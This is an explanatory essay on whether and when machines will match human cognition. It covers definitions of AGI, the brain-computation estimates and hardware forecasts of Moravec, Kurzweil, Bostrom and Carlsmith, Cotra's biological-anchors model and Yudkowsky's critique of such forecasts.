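# Whether Machines Will Surpass Human Cognition Within Decades, and Whether They Should Copy Biology

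## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), neuroscience and the philosophy of mind have argued since the 1950s about whether machines will equal human thinking, and how closely a machine would have to resemble a brain to do so. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) note in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that many pioneers worked in both AI and neuroscience, and that the two fields had less contact as each grew more complex.

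People who argue about the future of thinking machines often treat three separate claims as one. The date claim is that machines will match or exceed people within decades. The method claim is that engineers should take principles from biology, meaning the general rules that make a brain work, and leave aside details such as its particular cells, chemicals and wiring. The substrate claim concerns the physical material that carries out a process, and people disagree about whether silicon chips can support intelligence.

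A person's view on one of these questions does not reliably predict their view on the others. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), Chris Eliasmith predicted convincing artificial minds within fifty years. Eliasmith builds computer models of the brain and expects them to guide the work, but thinks engineers do not need to understand the brain completely. Hassabis and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind also want to draw principles from the brain, yet they call human-level AI a "daunting task" and offer no timetable. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador wants AI to draw more on biology than they do. *A critique of pure learning* argues that people want machines to match human abilities so closely that only something built much like a brain will succeed. The philosopher John Searle holds that understanding depends on causal powers that brains have because of their biology, and that running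 a program does not supply those powers.

| Who | Date | Method | Substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliasmith | Within about fifty years of 2015 | Principles, learned from working brain models | Other materials can carry a mind; brain-like chips would save power |
| Hassabis and colleagues | None given | Principles | The biological material matters little |
| Zador | None given | A structure much like the brain's | No objection to artificial networks |
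| Searle | None given | No program is enough, however engineers write it | Understanding needs the brain's causal powers, which some other material might also have |

The three claims can be accepted or rejected in eight combinations, all of them logically consistent. This includes what is perhaps the hardest pairing to believe, an early date and the view that silicon cannot carry intelligence. Someone who agrees with Searle can expect computers to outperform every accountant and chemist by 2040 while denying that they understand any accounting or chemistry, and could also expect machines made of living cells. The claims still bear on each other as evidence. Anyone who thinks that engineers must copy the brain in detail has a reason to expect a later date, because much of that detail is still unknown.

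### What "human-level" can mean

A claim about when machines will surpass human cognition needs a threshold, and forecasters have used very different ones. The narrowest is performance on a single task. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly forty. Eliasmith recalls that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, few observers thought the win had advanced the understanding of cognition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a programmer can now, without much difficulty, write a chess program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever.

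A much wider threshold is human-level cognition, meaning performance equal to a person's across the range of mental tasks people do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of mental testing, divides it into ten areas such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each area ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5's scores were uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

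Others set the bar at paid work. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is wider than the Hendrycks test in two ways. Much paid work is physical, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills. They also compare machines with one educated adult, while the economy draws on the specialised knowledge of millions. But the charter's standard is looser in that "most" allows for jobs that machines still do badly.

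Cost is a further threshold. A system that does an accountant's job for ten times the salary matches the accountant in ability but is too expensive to replace them. Surveys of AI researchers therefore often cover high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The choice of threshold can change a forecast by decades, so a date means little without the question it answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also be able to do every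 job. The thresholds alone therefore cannot explain why the second date is 69 years later, and the wording of the questions must have affected the answers too.

Any comparison with human cognition must also specify which human. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to add up the results. It adds that people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Conversely, what people find easiest, like walking, is hard for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier. Researchers have long known this as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to evolution, which adapted people to survive in the physical world but did not select for skill at chess.

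A machine can be far better than people at one task and worse at another for decades, so "surpass" has no single date. Machines match a well-educated adult at different abilities in different years. They did so early in chess, where programs could beat ordinary adult players well before Deep Blue beat the world champion. They would reach the threshold for all abilities only when they matched the last one, and the threshold for most paid work somewhere in between, when the matched abilities covered more than half of the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the strict reading to the scores from 2025 and concludes that those systems did not qualify as AGI, because the strict reading requires parity on every ability and a high average does not make up for a zero in memory.

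In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped to write the Hendrycks definition, but Forrester, a consultancy, complains that he then argued from a more demanding list of ten requirements, some of them closer to superintelligence. Huang, Marcus and Forrester could all agree about what GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they may define AGI differently.

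### Marr's three levels

The method claim also needs more precise terms than "principles" and "details". These usually come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who once believed that a thorough study of the brain's circuits would explain everything. He developed a theory that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, acts as a memory for motor skills, but was disappointed to find that the theory, even if it was right, did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) concluded that any machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

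At the level of *computation*, the question is what the cash register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Reordering the goods, or splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately, should not change the total. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Addition is the only operation that meets all these conditions.

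The *algorithm* level describes how the register adds. The designer must choose a way to write numbers and a procedure for adding them. Thirty-seven is 37 in ordinary numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and which procedure works depends on the notation. Adding digits from the right and carrying works well for ordinary numerals and binary but hardly at all for Roman numerals.

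The *implementation* level concerns the physical device. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same procedure as the register, with neurons and a pencil in place of wires and transistors. Marr's other example is an unbeatable tic-tac-toe computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

These levels make the method claim fairly exact. Principles belong to the levels of computation and algorithm, which cover the problem the brain solves, the form in which it holds information, and the procedure it follows, while details belong to implementation. Hassabis and colleagues draw the same line and regard biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement". They contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to reproduce neural circuits closely, and with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of neurons. Sharwood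 Smith (2026), in *Mind versus machine*, moves further from biology and suggests that AI developers look to models of the mind before they look to neurons.

The line is harder to draw in practice. Most neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. If the exact timing of the pulses carries information, then pulses are part of the algorithm and an engineer may need them. If they are only an efficient way to send a signal down a long fibre, they are a detail. Nobody can tell which from the pulses alone. Marr accepted that the levels constrain each other a little. Biological wiring grows in three dimensions and takes few resources, so a brain has around ten thousand times as many connections as cells, while the flat wiring of a conventional chip favours doing things one after another. Some philosophers of science object more strongly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,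 they regard the levels as simplified views of one mechanism and want explanations that cover all of it at once. Their objection matters most for a position like Zador's, because the "structure" of a brain is partly procedure and partly anatomy.

### Function and material

The child and the cash register also illustrate the ideas behind the substrate claim. *Functionalism* is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is what it does. On this view, a state is pain because injury causes it and it leads to distress, wincing and avoidance, whatever it is made of. *Multiple realizability* is the thesis that the same kind of mental state can take many physical forms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives the standard example, in which pain corresponds to one physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. The Stanford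 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* records that philosophers used this thesis to argue against the theory that mental states are identical to brain states, and that early functionalists built on it.

*Substrate independence* applies the idea to machines. It is the thesis that the same cognition could run on different materials. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, counts a process as multiply realizable if different materials "actually or possibly" carry it. Addition has many actual cases, but every undisputed case of a complete human mind runs on neurons, so for minds the thesis still concerns what is possible. Searle left open whether some other material could do what a brain does, and denied only that running the right program is enough for understanding.

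### Neural networks, training and FLOP

Most of today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions. Each unit in a modern network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as replacing anything negative with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ produces

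*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

where the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant and *f* is the rule. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The resemblance to biology is loose: the weights play the part of the connections between nerve cells, and most of what happens inside a living cell has no counterpart.

Training means finding good weights. A network usually starts with random ones and produces nonsense. The training program gives it an example, such as a sentence with the last word missing, and measures how far its answer is from the right one. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. The program changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more examples. Eventually the network can do the task,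 although no programmer has written rules for it. Developers often freeze the weights at this point, which probably helps to explain why GPT-5 could score zero for storing new memories despite its broad knowledge.

Researchers measure this arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A unit with 1,000 inputs needs about 2,000 FLOP to produce its output, and a layer of 1,000 such units needs about two million. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second, so it relates to FLOP as miles per hour relates to miles. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model, so a developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or with fewer chips over years.

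Forecasters also measure brains in FLOP/s, but this is less straightforward because neurons do not multiply decimals. Forecasters must first decide whether a machine would need to reproduce only the pulses that pass between cells or also the chemistry inside each cell. The more detail they include, the higher their estimate of the brain's speed.

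## Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts from computer hardware

One way to forecast when machines will catch up with the human brain is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do a brain's work, then extend the trend in how much computing a fixed sum buys until it reaches that level. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind.

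### Moravec's calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement and sends the results to the brain. Robot vision programs do a similar job, and engineers can count the instructions they use. Moravec used this comparison to estimate how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue.

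The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports on a small patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in one patch, so it needs 100 million for the whole image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which brings the total to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied once more:

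10⁶ patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time without imitating the cells.

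The final multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec scaled by volume because he thought evolution could build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. If he had scaled by neuron count, using his own figures of 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, the multiplier would have been 1,000 and his estimate a hundred times lower.

Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency. An estimate ten times higher would have fit the match equally well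 if the efficiency were one three-hundredth, so the match gives Moravec's estimate little support.

Moravec then asked when this much computing would cost about $1,000, arguing that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what any person can do. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, about a million times too slow, so their speed would have to double 20 times. That would happen by 2017 if speed doubled every year, as it was doing in the late 1990s, or by 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, as it had in the 1980s. Moravec predicted that it would happen in the 2020s.

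### What *Mind Children* predicted

Moravec had given earlier dates. In 1978 he argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that computers were a million times too weak and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his estimate of the brain's speed rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988) and 10¹⁴ a decade later.

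Readers disagree about whether *Mind Children* predicted 2010, 2028 or 2030. The book gives different dates for different machines. If the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the required 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) later described the forecast as humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, which means 2028, and Moravec's 2004 account gives the same price with "about 2020 or 2030". The 2010 date therefore applies only to the most expensive hardware. A date close to 2030 is fairer for judging Moravec by the arrival of humanlike machines.

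### Kurzweil's curve and his two dates

Kurzweil put the brain's speed a hundred times higher than Moravec did. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that reproducing what every region of the brain does would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the important behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

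He also expected faster progress in hardware. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2005, so he fitted a curve in which the growth rate itself grows:

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Here *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023 the right-hand side is about 16, so $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for one brain. For 2049 it is about 26, so $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, his figure for ten billion brains.

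Kurzweil is better known for two other forecasts. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test, by conversing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, by 2029, and he expects the "singularity", a profound and disruptive expansion of human capability, in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he arrived at 2045. He projected that by the early 2030s the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough to add 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity each year, equal to that of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s the yearly addition would be a billion times larger, which is when he placed the singularity. AI Impacts objects that he never explains why the multiple should be a billion, or why adding the equivalent of all human brains every year would not already be disruptive.

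Kurzweil's 2029 date is much easier to check than his 2045 date. In an interview about his 2024 book, he told Science Friday that what he had forecast for 2029 would probably happen sooner, and that he was keeping the 2045 date. He still held to his forecast in September 2026, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

### What a thousandfold error costs

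In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He took the lower figure from Moravec and calculated the upper one from 10¹¹ neurons, each with 5,000 synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), 100 signals per second at each synapse and about 5 bits per signal. He used this range to outline a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of this century. In 2008 he added that he had meant only to present the case for it, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

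The two ends of Bostrom's range differ by a factor of a thousand, which sounds ruinous for a forecast. While computing power keeps doubling, the delay from underestimating the brain is

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

If an estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times too low, computers need about ten more doublings in speed to make up the difference, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten doublings take ten years if speed doubles every 12 months, 15 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 20 years if it doubles every two years. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, depending on the doubling time. Large mistakes about the brain therefore delay the forecast date by a limited number of years, but only if the trend holds, and Bostrom did not trust the trend for more than about fifteen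 years.

### Why estimates of the brain differ

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

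Carlsmith explains the count in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ pulses cross synapses each second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, which alone makes his count 100 to 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith's firing rates would. Their upper figures agree only because Carlsmith allows more computation for each pulse.

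Estimates based on the retina vary even more. Carlsmith notes that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signalling that something expected is missing. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, while Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ for the entire brain. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, volume or energy. Scaling up the network-based figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because the networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

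All these figures also estimate how much computing power would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better engineer might need only half as many.

The science writer John Horgan doubts that anyone knows what to count when estimating the brain's computing power. In *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, published in Scientific American, he points out that most simulations treat the neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, as the basic unit of information. The brain may also process information at levels below and above the single neuron, in codes that nobody understands and that may change with experience.

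Carlsmith answers that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can simplify everything else. This is a good reason to leave out most of the chemistry, but the signals may still take a lot of computation. One very detailed network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, or 40 years at two years each, so Horgan's objection could delay a forecast date by decades. The objection affects Moravec's estimate less, because he never counted spikes. He counted the instructions a program needs to do the retina's job, though he described that job too narrowly.

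### How the hardware turned out

Most of the predictions about hardware have come true or nearly so.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer, before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer, before 2030 | Reached or close by 2026, depending on how one counts |
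| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing, around 2023 | Missed by a factor of at least 20 |
| Bostrom, lower figure | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | The Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 |

The results for $1,000 machines depend on what counts as an operation. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil gives a recent figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. That is five times Moravec's target and a twentieth of the 2023 value on Kurzweil's own curve. Carlsmith's prices imply a lower figure. In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³. A fiftyfold gain since then would be suspiciously fast, and the two figures probably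 count different kinds of arithmetic, since chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. If Carlsmith's figure doubled every two years, $1,000 would buy about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2026, just short of Moravec's target with more than three years to go.

Memory has not kept up with processing speed. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep having about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. A typical $1,000 computer now has tens of gigabytes of working memory, thousands of times too little. Carlsmith warns that a machine that cannot store the information it needs, or move it quickly enough, will leave much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

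### Hardware without a design

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, and no humanlike machine followed. In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, explained why faster hardware alone should not be expected to produce one. He compared computing power to marble. A cathedral needs plenty of marble, but also a design and people who know how to build it. Winfield added that human intelligence depends on having a body, and that even a machine with the right design might need years to develop into the equivalent of an adult.

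Kurzweil agreed that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the design to come from neuroscience, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. This argument is weak because doubling the data about the brain need not double our understanding of it. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years, so he could not show that the software would arrive by 2029.

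Moravec's reply has held up better. He argued that cheap computing makes it easier to find a design, because researchers can try more things. He estimated that evolution produced natural intelligence by trial and error in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and he thought engineers could search faster. He blamed the field's slow start on weak computers. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers could afford only about 1 MIPS each. When their computers improved in the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and robots began to drive long distances.

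The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), asking whether funders should then fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have enough in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson answered that the model still lacked the number of trials the search would take and the resources each would require. Without those numbers, Moravec's argument gives a good reason to expect AI sooner when computing is cheaper, but it can't be used to predict the year.

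Machine learning has since strengthened Moravec's case. Computing power helps to produce software in a way that marble does not help an architect to draw a cathedral, because training, as Carlsmith puts it, turns computation and data into programs that nobody would otherwise know how to write. This was hard to foresee in 1998, when Bostrom thought that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and guessed that neuroscience would supply better principles by about 2012. Developers instead used backpropagation to train far larger networks, including today's leading models. Winfield's point about bodies has held up longer. Robohub reported in October 2026 that no robot could yet reliably do all of a household's laundry.

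The original method also leaves out training. It estimates only when people will be able to afford a machine that *runs* a humanlike program, but producing the program takes much more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec foresaw that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would do the learning and copy the results into each robot. But he based his date on the price of the computer inside the robot, whereas Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used estimates of the brain's speed to work out the cost of training.

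## Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She defines this as a model whose copies, working together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she associates it with economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. A model could meet this definition without human-level cognition if it were very good at research or business and poor at much else.

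The calculation starts with the number of operations that developers would have needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Cotra then projected three trends: how much a developer will spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar buys, and how fast better methods reduce the number needed. The forecast date is the first year in which

spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better methods

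Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra could not directly estimate how much computation training one would take. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had gone into producing it. The answer depends on what counts as producing a brain, so she worked through six possibilities, which she called biological anchors.

### A lifetime and an evolutionary history

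The lifetime anchor compares training a model with growing up. Cotra took the brain's speed to be about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's work, and allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about ten times the computation DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought a machine would need roughly a thousand times more computation than the brain, because machines learn from far more data. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words, which would take a person about a hundred of these 32-year lifetimes to read. AlphaStar needed 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also inherit a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces and solid objects.

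The thousandfold adjustment gives 10²⁷ FLOP, but Cotra put only a 5% probability on the lifetime anchor. If it were right, there was a large chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and she would have expected one to do so. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million, and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This moved the anchor's median to 10²⁸.

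The evolution anchor covers the computation in every animal's nervous system since neurons first appeared. Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. She based the number of animals on nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10²¹ are alive at any time, and allowed each worm 10,000 FLOP/s:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Larger brains hardly change the total. All the people alive today together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and people have existed for only a tiny fraction of those 600 million years.

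Cotra gave the evolution anchor a 10% weight and suspected that its estimate of the computation needed was too high. Evolution kept populations far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Training AlphaStar took less computation than a second of evolution, so by this measure it should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

### Networks the size of a brain

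Cotra put most of her confidence, 65%, in three anchors that start from the brain's speed and then use the known behaviour of neural networks to work out the cost of training. She assumed that a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each "subjective second", meaning the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. This is ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. A network of that kind, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training cost is then

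training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *N* is the number of training examples, and *H* is the "effective horizon", the number of subjective seconds in each example. Larger networks need more examples. Cotra estimated that *N* grows with the number of weights raised to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples for a network this size.

The effective horizon was her largest uncertainty. It measures how much experience the model has to go through before the training program can tell whether a change to the weights helped. When a model predicts the next word, the program can check the answer within about a second. If the task is to master a new profession, the program might have to wait for subjective years. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, the formula gives

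10¹⁶ × 32 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Cotra's own median for short horizons is 10³¹, probably because she multiplied whole ranges of possible values, while this calculation uses only their midpoints. The range for medium horizons centres on about nine hours, and the range for long horizons on about a year.

Which range applies depends on whether a model can learn long tasks from short ones. Cotra cited evidence that it sometimes can, including OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which trained with a horizon of only two minutes and beat people at matches lasting about 20. Its fast tactics made up for its mediocre strategy. But she thought a transformative model might have to learn complex new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution may have needed whole human lifetimes to select for that ability.

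The genome anchor still assumes the brain's speed and a long horizon, but far fewer adjustable weights, about 750 million, which is the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched only through short genomes that can grow into brains, not through all possible brains, and engineers might manage something similar. Cotra was sceptical, partly because mice have genomes about as long as ours. She also calculated that if genome length determined the cost of training, a model that could learn new video games as well as a person would have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had managed to build one.

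| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The probabilities are Cotra's judgements, and she expected other people's to differ. The three anchors that require the least compute total 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%, so the median of the whole estimate is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The evolution and lifetime anchors affect the extremes much more than the median.

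### From operations to a year

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also expected better methods to halve the number of operations needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, the results were about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

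Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, better methods would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10³³ by 2025. That is 13 million times what $1 billion would buy that year, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves a gap of about 24 doublings. Each year, higher spending closes the gap by half a doubling, cheaper hardware by 0.4 and better methods by another half. At that combined rate of 1.4 doublings a year, the gap closes after 17 years, in 2042. Cotra's median is ten years later, partly because her trends flatten over time and partly because she allowed for anchors that require more compute.

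In 2022 she brought her median forward to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had thought. At 1.4 doublings a year, that correction brings the forecast forward by a little over two years. She also lowered the threshold. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research work, because the resulting systems would soon be able to automate the rest. The 2020 and 2022 medians are therefore for slightly different events, and some of the ten-year difference comes from the lower threshold.

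### Does biology constrain the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this approach would have failed even with better numbers. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of mostly imaginary conversations in which he tells Moravec, Kurzweil and their successors that they have all made the same mistake. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take comparisons of their computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one uses it.

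Yudkowsky points out that most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times a second, so anything a person recognises at a glance must take at most about a hundred steps in sequence, with vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. Chips can perform billions of steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate slow parallel ones by doing their work in turn, but slow parallel machines often can't imitate a fast sequential one. He is therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind equal to a person's that uses fewer operations per second than the brain.

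He argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. Biology adds a single data point, the amount of computing that evolution needed with no knowledge of how to build minds.

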